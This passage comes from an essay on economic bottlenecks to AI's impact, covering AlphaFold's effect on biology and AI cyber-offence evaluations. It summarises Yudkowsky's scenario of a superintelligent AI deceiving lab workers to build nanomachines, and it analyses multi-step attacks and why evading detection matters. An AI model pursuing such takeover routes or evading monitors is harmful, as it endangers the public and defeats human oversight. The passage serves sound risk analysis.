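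The second is that tenfold is a very high threshold. Benjamin Jones points out that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, people 150 years from now would be about 50 times richer than people today, though that gain would take most of the 150 years to build up.

### Infinite software, two percent richer

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones asked what would happen if the country suddenly had an infinite amount of it, and answered that "we'd be just 2% richer".

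The formula behind his answer comes from a paper he wrote with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It contains the same information as θ, since σ = 1/(1 − θ), and θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 1/2. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy and machines become infinitely good at it, while the labour and equipment going into every other task stay the same, output grows by a factor of

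fixed inputs: [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

For software, with σ at 1/2, this is 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9 percent.

Benjamin Jones's formula looks different because his laboratory can move its money. Written with σ, and with s for the share of spending, his limit is

movable budget: [1/(1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ))

The two exponents differ by one, so the second result is always 1/(1 − s) times the first. The factor reflects the money that infinitely good machines free up for other work. A laboratory that no longer has to pay for half of its work can spend twice as much on the other half. With σ at 1/2, unlimited software would make the country about 4 percent richer instead of 2 percent if the people and equipment now producing software could all move to other work and be equally productive there.

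The difference matters more for larger shares. Jones and Tonetti imagine infinitely good machines doing all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of the economy. If σ is 0.3 and everyone else carries on as before, output rises by about 19 percent. If the displaced people and equipment could take up the remaining work without loss, output would rise by 78 percent, which is still short of an industrial revolution. The smaller figure is closer to the truth for the first year or two, because accountants need time to retrain as electricians, and the larger one is a ceiling for later years.

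When something becomes abundant and other tasks can't easily use the extra, its price falls faster than its use grows. Computers are a good historical example. A chip today has tens of millions of times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Since then, both the number of radiologists and their pay have risen. Charles Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of their job.

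### How long the weak links last

These calculations keep the list of automated tasks fixed, but in reality it keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing the list in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks.

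Their evidence for this is weaker than the precise figure suggests. They asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines were doing in each decade. If the rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT gave, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then project the economy forward, letting automation produce new ideas, which produce more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do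 some essential tasks. Infinite incomes are a sign that the equations no longer describe an economy. The paper is preliminary, and by the May talk, projected growth for 2040 in the fast version had risen to 13 percent.

If people permanently kept 5 percent of tasks and machines became infinitely productive at the other 95 percent, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti guess is half a percent a year.

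The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of this framework but expects the human weak links to disappear much sooner. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that could stay human for decades include sitting with a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots, which he expects to match a typical worker around the end of the decade. He may be right, but his prediction doesn't support the claim that one superhuman capability is enough. In his account, growth takes off because machines can do nearly everything.

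Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model itself. He notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. He also doubts that people and machines simply replace each other within a task. If they do a task together, a better machine makes the person faster at the work that was the bottleneck. Coey admits that he is only listing possible extensions, and that building a model with them would be much harder.

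Firms can also rearrange the work and drop steps that have become a nuisance. A shop that moves online, for example, doesn't need a machine that can arrange a window display. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling soil by hand, then with an ox, then with a satellite-guided tractor, but they keep the list of tasks fixed. A capability that looks useless in a job as it is now organized may become valuable once somebody redesigns the job around it. This usually takes years, and factories took decades to make good use of electricity.

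Experts seem to disagree mainly about how much the links limit AI's impact. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

In a San Francisco Fed talk (*Chad Jones*, 2025), Charles Jones said he expected AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years, though not necessarily over the next five. He thinks weak links will slow the change.

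### The same sum in reverse

*Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that the slow arrival of AI's benefits may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks. This assumes that the risks will not arrive before the benefits.

In an essay with the same title as his May talk, Charles Jones writes that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, "they may actually speed up the risks". His example is an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering. A malicious person could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab, even if the AI weren't good at banking or virology.

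The logic is simple. Suppose that something works only if all 20 of its parts work:

works = part 1 works and part 2 works and … and part 20 works

It follows that

fails = part 1 breaks or part 2 breaks or … or part 20 breaks

Building something requires every link to work, so anyone trying to do damage needs to break only one. This makes damage a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the single most successful attempt.

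Suppose a system has 20 parts and fails if any one of them breaks. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of breaking each part, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of failure is 64 percent. If the attacker gains a strength that raises the chance of breaking one particular part from 5 to 50 percent, the chance of failure rises to 81 percent. If the defender instead gains a strength that makes one part unbreakable, the chance of failure falls only to 62 percent.

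The software example shows the same asymmetry. With σ at 1/2 and fixed inputs, if the country's supply of software changes to x times its present level, output changes to

1 / (0.98 + 0.02/x)

times its present level. As x goes to infinity, this gives the familiar gain of 2 percent. If 90 percent of the software stops working, x is 0.1 and output falls by 15 percent. If 99 percent of it stops working, output falls by 66 percent. The model is therefore far more hopeful about what a superhuman programmer could destroy than about what one could build, if hopeful is the word.

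I would not take the 66 percent literally, because economists estimate σ from ordinary times, when nothing collapses. People would go back to paper and telephones, but they would have to do it quickly. A slow recovery would still be a disaster for anyone who needed a hospital that week.

### Backups, repairs and shared flaws

The 64 percent figure depends on some pessimistic assumptions: the parts have no backups, nobody repairs them, and each breaks independently of the others.

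Backups greatly reduce this risk. If each of the 20 parts has a spare that also has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking, a part and its spare both break with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 pairs fails falls from 64 percent to about 5 percent. The attacker still needs only one pair to fail, but must now break both parts of it, so a link with several good substitutes is no longer a weak link.

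Spares help much less if they have the same flaws as the originals. Running the same program on two servers protects against a burnt-out power supply but not against a security flaw in the program. If one in five part failures also disables the spare, the chance that at least one pair fails rises from 5 to about 21 percent. If every failure does, the chance goes back to 64 percent. An attacker with a superhuman skill is especially able to cause these shared failures, because one discovery can be used against every copy of the same design.

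On average, one of the 20 parts breaks, whether or not their failures are dependent. If the failures are independent, something breaks 64 percent of the time, but usually only one or two parts. If the parts always fail together, there is only a 5 percent chance that anything breaks, but then everything does. Dependence therefore lowers the risk of failure for a machine that needs all of its parts. But for a country with 20 separate power grids, any one of which it can do without for a while, dependence raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all the grids fail at once.

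Repair limits how long the damage lasts. If something runs for an average of t days before an attack stops it, and takes r days to mend, it is out of action for this share of the time:

r / (t + r)

If a system runs for t = 30 days between a repair and the next stoppage, and the repair takes r = 3 days, it is stopped 9 percent of the time. If the repair also takes 30 days, it is stopped half the time. The skill needed to find a flaw in a program is often enough to fix it, so AI may shorten r as well as t. But repair is a form of building, so every step has to work. Somebody has to write the fix, test it and install it on every machine that needs it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix.

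Attackers also have to build something. They may need to choose a target, get access, avoid notice and do real damage once inside. If AI makes one step of a five-step plan certain to succeed and the other four each have an even chance, the plan works about 6 percent of the time. This is Kremer's model applied to crime, and it explains why superhuman skill at one step doesn't automatically make a criminal superhuman at the whole attack.

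Attackers can try again, though, and they need only one success. Twenty independent attempts at that plan would have a 72 percent chance of at least one success. Cheap software makes it easy to repeat an attempt when every step happens on a computer, but repeating it is much harder when each attempt uses up money or rare materials, or when the first failure alerts the police.

The asymmetry is therefore real, but it applies less widely than the chain metaphor implies. It is strongest when the target depends on something with no independent substitute, the AI's skill covers the hard steps of the attack, and the damage is difficult to undo. Charles Jones's two examples differ in how easily the damage can be undone. A bank can restore yesterday's records and reverse many of the payments if the attacker hasn't reached the backups, but nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread.

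## Protein structure prediction: the case with the longest record

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and what a protein can do depends on its folded shape. Finding that shape used to take a research team months or years. In 2020, an AI system called AlphaFold 2 could predict it from the protein's amino acid sequence, which was the only thing the system could do. Biologists have had its predictions since 2021, long enough to check how one superhuman ability affected biological research.

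### A forecast from 2008

Protein folding featured in a well-known AI takeover scenario long before AlphaFold. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligent AI that thinks far faster than people and starts with little more than an internet connection. It solves the folding problem well enough to write DNA sequences for proteins with specific chemical functions. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, then gets someone, through payment or deception, to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines, until the AI can rearrange matter on a large scale. This might take about a week. Yudkowsky presented the scenario only as one route he had thought of, and expected a smarter mind to find a better one.

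The AI in that story is good at everything, so the story doesn't show that one strength would be enough. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from a wiki about AI alignment, comes much closer to saying so. It describes an AI that would have potentially pivotal capabilities "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". To qualify, the AI must be able to

1. predict the structures of proteins,
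2. run the method in reverse to design new proteins, and
3. solve engineering problems well enough to get from proteins to molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom.

The important word is "and". This is a conjunctive rule, and a system that can only predict structures fails it.

AlphaFold 2 predicts structures superbly but cannot engineer anything, so a system can have one of these abilities without having all three. A defender could still group them into a single domain, such as molecular engineering. Arbital refers to "domain-specific engineering acumen" as if it were one thing, and domains have no natural boundaries. But "molecular engineering" would be hard to score as a single line in a capability profile.

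### What AlphaFold did to the forecast

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AlphaFold 2 in an online chat with invited guests, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published a transcript. He recalled that in 2008 people had doubted whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. AlphaFold 2, a system far below superintelligence, had since done it. In the same chat he imagined an AI that was superhuman only at engineering proteins and the tiny machines they might build, and worse than a person at manipulating people. He clearly still thought that a lopsided system could be immensely powerful.

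Yudkowsky defended the later steps by arguing that protein folding must be quite regular, since evolution managed to improve proteins gradually, and that a clever designer can usually exploit regularity. The designer could also use only proteins that fold especially predictably and avoid the awkward ones that occur in nature. For the machines, he relied on Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which calculates how well machines the size of bacteria could perform. These machines would use chemical bonds much stronger than the weak forces that hold a folded protein in shape. Yudkowsky was even more certain that such machines are possible than that superintelligence is.

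Drexler's calculations are about finished machines, though, and don't show how to build the first one from proteins in a beaker of water, the step the story depends on.

One critic pointed out that AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from a protein's relatives in other species, and a newly invented protein has no relatives. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaFold had not solved the whole problem, in the sense that nobody could give it a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it in a wet, crowded environment. He added that one would have to solve this problem to get nanotechnology from proteins, and that this is why nobody has done it yet.

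That is a large concession. He had also considered structure prediction the hardest or least likely step on the path to nanotechnology. Machines achieved it in 2020, but they have not yet achieved the steps he thought easier. He was right that machines would predict protein structures, and his critics were wrong, but that success is weaker evidence about the other steps than he suggests.

Errors are another difficulty. Suppose a molecular machine needs 50 new proteins, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working as designed. The chance that all 50 work is about 0.5 percent. If each protein has a 99 percent chance, the figure rises to about 60 percent. A plan that has to succeed at the first attempt therefore needs extremely reliable predictions. A designer with a laboratory can replace the failures one by one, but that takes longer than a week and gives people more opportunities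 to notice.

*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* makes a more theoretical objection. Protein folding is NP-hard in standard mathematical models, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. Evolution's success shows only that the proteins that evolved can fold, and finding them took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. This is correct, but an engineer doesn't need to solve every case, and AlphaFold does well on natural proteins regardless of how hard the worst cases are. The objection is stronger against the idea that success with natural proteins will carry over to any protein that somebody might want.

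People have made some progress on protein design. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. Designing a protein with a chosen shape is still far from building a working factory.

### One ability, almost overnight

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Their order is cheap to read from DNA, and public databases contain hundreds of millions of sequences. Determining a protein's shape, however, usually involves firing x-rays at a crystal of the protein or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope, and a single structure can cost $100,000 or more. In half a century, researchers published about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

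Searching every possible shape would take far too long. By one famous estimate, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible arrangements. A protein that passed through 10¹³ of them per second would need 10³⁴ seconds to cover them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Modern prediction programs instead use clues from evolution. They line up versions of a protein from many species and find positions that tend to change together. If a change at position 20 usually comes with a change at position 75, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are far apart on the chain. Enough of these clues rule out most shapes. AlphaFold 2 uses these clues very well, and works nearly as well when it has no similar structure to copy from.

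Every two years since 1994, a competition has tested how well programs predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released. The score depends on how many amino acids a program places close enough to their correct positions, and the judges treat 90 as equivalent to an experiment. Up to 2016, the winners' average rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Andrei Lupas, a biologist and one of the assessors, said AlphaFold 2 would "change everything".

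In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, nearly three times as many as experimenters had produced in 50 years. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) explain why this is a good test. The breakthrough surprised the field, so researchers had not rearranged their work in advance, and it came early enough to leave several years of data. AlphaFold's task is also well defined, whereas a chatbot might be helping a scientist with anything from statistics to grant applications.

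AlphaFold 2 is extremely capable at one task, predicting protein structures. It can't choose a disease to work on, run an experiment, or persuade anyone to mix vials.

### The experimenters kept working

AlphaFold does not seem to have replaced the people who determine structures by experiment, which should have reduced the number of new experimental structures. Hill and Stein counted about 61,600 experimental structures that researchers deposited in the main public archive between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits hardly changed after July 2021, and may have risen slightly. Experimental structures also appeared in leading journals about as often as before.

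Near the end of the period, more than 60 percent of new deposits used data that teams had collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Experimenters did not move in large numbers to proteins that are difficult for AlphaFold, though Hill and Stein mention another study that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

Habit may be part of the reason researchers still determine protein structures by experiment, because people who have spent decades learning to crystallize proteins may not want to stop. But the predictions also have limits. A comparison of around 100 structures with their predictions found that AlphaFold had misplaced about 10 percent of the amino acids whose positions it predicted with very high confidence. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default shape, and proteins move. A drug designer may need to know a protein's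 shape with a particular molecule attached, so drug teams still do the experiment.

Experimental methods did change. To get from an x-ray pattern to a structure, crystallographers usually start with the known shape of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. This shortcut was often unavailable for proteins with no close relative in the archive. Before AlphaFold, teams working on these proteins used it about 40 percentage points less often than other teams. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. By then, more than half of the reported starting models for these proteins came from AlphaFold, compared with about a tenth for other proteins.

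So AlphaFold became an excellent aid in the one job it might have taken over. That is a large change to a laboratory method in under three years, though it falls far short of "change everything".

### More biology, but no sign of more drugs

To measure effects outside structural biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins that AlphaFold revealed much about with proteins it revealed little about. About 8 percent of the roughly 550,000 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little, but for the rest it provided mostly new information. If AlphaFold helped research, the number of papers about the newly revealed proteins should have grown faster than the number about the others.

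The two groups started from very different levels. Proteins with known structures had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each, depending on how one counts, so comparing the number of added papers would have been misleading. Hill and Stein compared growth rates:

relative increase = (growth factor for newly revealed proteins ÷ growth factor for already solved proteins) − 1

For example, if papers on newly revealed proteins rose from 100 to 130 while those on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,040, the relative increase would be 1.30/1.04 − 1, or 25 percent.

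The increase was 16 to 25 percent on average after AlphaFold's release and 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before 2021, which makes a coincidence less likely. Papers about the newly revealed proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers about the other group did.

A predicted protein structure can lead to new biology, as it did in research on fertilization. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that sperm must recognize a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs, but didn't know how they do it. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, suggested that it joins two others on the sperm to form a group that fits Bouncer. The team's further experiments supported this. The discovery depended on AlphaFold's good guess and on a team that already had the question, the fish and the skills to pursue it.

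The 40 percent figure compares two groups of proteins and does not measure growth in biology as a whole. Some of the gain may have come from scientists switching from one group to the other. By the averages above, newly revealed proteins accounted for only about 40 to 55 percent of the earlier papers. Even if none of the extra work on them displaced work on the other proteins, an average relative increase of 16 to 25 percent implies only about 6 to 14 percent more research in total.

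Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and knowing the protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that fits, so structure prediction was also expected to help drug research. Hill and Stein found no increase by 2024 in published tests of whether small molecules bind to the proteins whose structures were newly revealed, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. Drug companies also keep many such tests private.

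As many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them, so a shortage of targets isn't the explanation. More likely, a company needs to know what a protein does and whether blocking it would help a patient before it starts testing molecules, and a structure alone can't answer either question. The weak-link model of research predicts this. The missing knowledge may be on its way, since research connecting the newly revealed proteins to disease had risen considerably by 2024.

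The method also cannot detect a speedup that applies equally to all proteins. If AlphaFold had sped up drug research on every protein by 30 percent, the two growth factors would have risen together and the formula would still give zero. Hill and Stein's result is therefore good evidence that companies had not rushed to the newly revealed proteins, but weaker evidence that AlphaFold has done nothing for drug discovery.

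### Why users look so much more productive

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report from the Innovation Growth Lab, seems at first to contradict the finding about experiments. It traced citations to the main AlphaFold papers and compared scientists whose work built on them with other structural biologists. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. Not all the results were flattering to AlphaFold, since the same scientists published only 2.5 percent more papers.

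Hill and Stein counted the output of the whole field, while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared some of its members with others. If a tenth of structural biologists used AlphaFold and each submitted 47 percent more structures because of it, the total would rise by less than 5 percent. A rise that small would be hard to see in a count that goes up and down every quarter.

Some of the difference between users and non-users may also have causes other than AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but matching can't separate AlphaFold's effect from that of a large grant if a laboratory wins the grant and starts using AlphaFold in the same year. They say their design can't establish strict causation. They also had to infer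 use from citations, and scientists often cite tools they rarely use.

The field might even have a fixed capacity. If AlphaFold users got x-ray machine time that would otherwise have gone to other researchers, they would submit more structures, but the total would stay the same.

Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited by a clinical article, such as a report of a trial. But the researchers who built on AlphaFold were no more likely than other researchers to have their work cited this way. Both can be true if, for example, a scientist who writes one medically useful paper every few years uses AlphaFold for that paper after 2021. AlphaFold papers would then look unusually useful to doctors, even though the scientist was producing no more useful work than before.

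Together, the studies suggest that AlphaFold made some tasks much easier and encouraged scientists to explore unfamiliar proteins, but changed their total output little. On several measures, its users did about as well as scientists who adopted other recent advances in structural biology, including some that involved no AI, which would be a major success for a new laboratory method.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

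According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that had finished phase 3, the large trials that compare a drug with the alternatives. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Other AI candidates have failed, one in phase 1 and another in phase 2.

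Whether zasocitinib should count as an AI-designed drug is disputed. Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics-based simulation along with machine learning, and there is no agreed rule about how much of a drug's design AI must do. Approval would be good news for computer-aided drug design generally, but we would learn little about AlphaFold from it.

A few failures don't say much either, because most drugs fail. FDA figures on the AIAIAI.FYI page put the share of drugs that move on at about 70 percent for phase 1, 33 percent for phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent for phase 3. Multiplying these gives

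0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.30 = about 6 to 7 percent

If AI designed molecules so well that all of them passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dose, and nothing else changed, the share passing all three phases would rise only to about 8 to 10 percent. Most failures come later, when a drug turns out not to help patients enough. Better molecules can help there too, but even a molecule that fits its target very well won't work if the target is the wrong protein.

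Isomorphic Labs, the company most closely descended from AlphaFold, has yet to test a drug in people. Hassabis founded it within Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021. In February 2026, it announced that its drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold 2's successor, on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), the system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide what is worth making in the laboratory.

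That November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported encouraging results from work on cancer and immune disease that had not yet reached human trials. It also raised another $5 billion, bringing its announced funding to $7.7 billion. It plans to spend the new money on better models, on knowledge of how diseases work, and on the staff and facilities for clinical trials. Nearly all of these are complements that AlphaFold lacks, and the company evidently thinks that AI can supply only some of them.

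### Is five years too short?

The lack of a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction is not evidence of failure in 2026, because a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. At that speed, a project that began with a prediction in July 2021 would produce a drug between 2031 and 2036. Even saquinavir, an HIV drug that regulators expedited during the AIDS emergency, took six years.

The reply is right about medicine, because five years is too short to conclude that protein prediction will never transform it, especially when research on the proteins whose structures were newly revealed is still growing. Early-stage drug research could have responded sooner and apparently didn't, but that may only mean that researchers have to understand the biology first.

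But the reply doesn't show that the ability was enough by itself. If AlphaFold eventually transforms medicine, it will do so after thousands of scientists have worked out what the proteins do and companies have paid for the trials. Other AI systems may do much of this work by then, in which case several capabilities will have produced the change.

The slow record in medicine offers little reassurance about deliberate harm. Much of the delay comes from checking that a drug is safe and works, and someone trying to hurt people would not need regulatory approval. DeepMind left viral proteins out of its public database for safety reasons, so it evidently thought the effects of a structure could depend on who used it.

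It would help to define what would count as transformation before the results come in. Benjamin Jones's threshold for research was a tenfold acceleration. The largest average effect in Hill and Stein's main comparison was a 1.4-fold increase, or 40 percent more papers on the newly revealed proteins relative to the others, in only part of biology.

One possible measure of change in medicine is the number of drug targets in use. Approved drugs now act on roughly 675 of the 4,500 possible targets. If that number doubled by the late 2030s, or if developing a drug took three or four years instead of the usual 10 to 15, medicine would have changed enormously, and it would be reasonable to ask how much of the change began with AlphaFold. A handful of good new drugs would not be a change of that size.

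The first sign of Yudkowsky's scenario would be a system that takes a description of a chemical job and reliably returns a protein that does it in real conditions. The next would be proteins that assemble into machines that build other machines. An even better score at predicting the shapes of natural proteins would not be evidence of either capability.

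## Cyber offence: the strongest candidate for direct harm

AlphaFold's predictions had to pass through laboratories, trials and regulators before they could help a patient. An AI system that breaks into computers depends much less on the outside world, because nearly all of its work is digital and the system is easy to copy. Most targets are already online, and many run the same software, so a method that works on one often works on others. Attackers also have an advantage over the people who build and secure these systems, because an attacker needs only one way in.

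The other complements are a target, a network connection and someone with a motive, none of which has ever been scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the companies thought organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets.

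### Finding a flaw and using it

A harmful cyberattack usually has four steps. The attacker finds a flaw in some software, works out how to exploit it, moves from machine to machine until they control their target, and then does damage that the victim can't quickly undo. An AI system may be superb at one of these steps and poor at another, so calling it "good at hacking" is too vague to be much use.

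In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and that the company added about 150 organisations to the programme.

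The company worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete attack.

Outside evidence supports the emphasis on exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

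Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of model use, and people who search that hard will find more flaws with almost any decent tool. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

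AI finds software flaws about as well as the best people and far faster, so whether it is superhuman depends on the measure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had not found any entirely new class of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Speed may be enough for an attacker. Looking for a way in is a best-shot problem, like searching for a drug molecule. Only the best attempt counts, so a thousand very good searchers will usually do better than one genius.

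Models have since improved at exploitation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
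| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers for the test, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get further. These results compare one model with another, and don't show whether either is better than the best human specialists. Neither model succeeded against fully hardened targets in these tests.

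### Running the whole operation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated networks to test whether AI models can carry out a whole cyberattack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and requires a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

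The improvement in the underlying skill was probably smaller than that doubling suggests. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each had to work the first time, a model that finished 30 percent of its attempts would be getting each step right 96.3 percent of the time:

0.963³² = 0.30

To finish 60 percent of its attempts, a model would need to get each step right 98.4 percent of the time. Models can retry a step, so the true figures differ, but the calculation shows why the ability to run long operations may appear suddenly. When each step is a little unreliable, the whole operation nearly always fails, and then a gain of two percentage points in reliability per step doubles the success rate.

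The AI Security Institute has also tracked the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

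These early networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the models started with a foothold inside, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute therefore built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reported that both models had solved the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

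Avoiding detection has improved much less. In Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they either succeed or get caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and gets the attacker caught with probability d, then

chance of succeeding before being caught = s / (s + d)

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, the defender catches half of the failures, and the attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are caught. The chance of being caught on each attempt, d, is then 0.35, and the attacker wins 46 percent of the time. Doubling the success rate to 60 percent raises this to 75 percent. Keeping the success rate at 30 percent but having the defender catch only a tenth of the failures raises it to 81 percent. Avoiding detection can therefore matter more than the more celebrated skill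 of breaking in, even though it looks minor on a list of cyber abilities. Likewise, a defender who monitors the network closely can compensate for some weak software.

None of these tests measures lasting damage, which in a real attack would also depend on whether the victim had backups, spare equipment or a way of working on paper. The closest to a test of physical harm is the institute's Cooling Tower network, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, but nobody was defending that network either.

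As of late 2026, AI finds and exploits flaws at superhuman speed and volume. In simulations, it runs whole operations against moderately defended networks about as well as a skilled team, and much faster. There is no good evidence that it is superhuman at the fourth step.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

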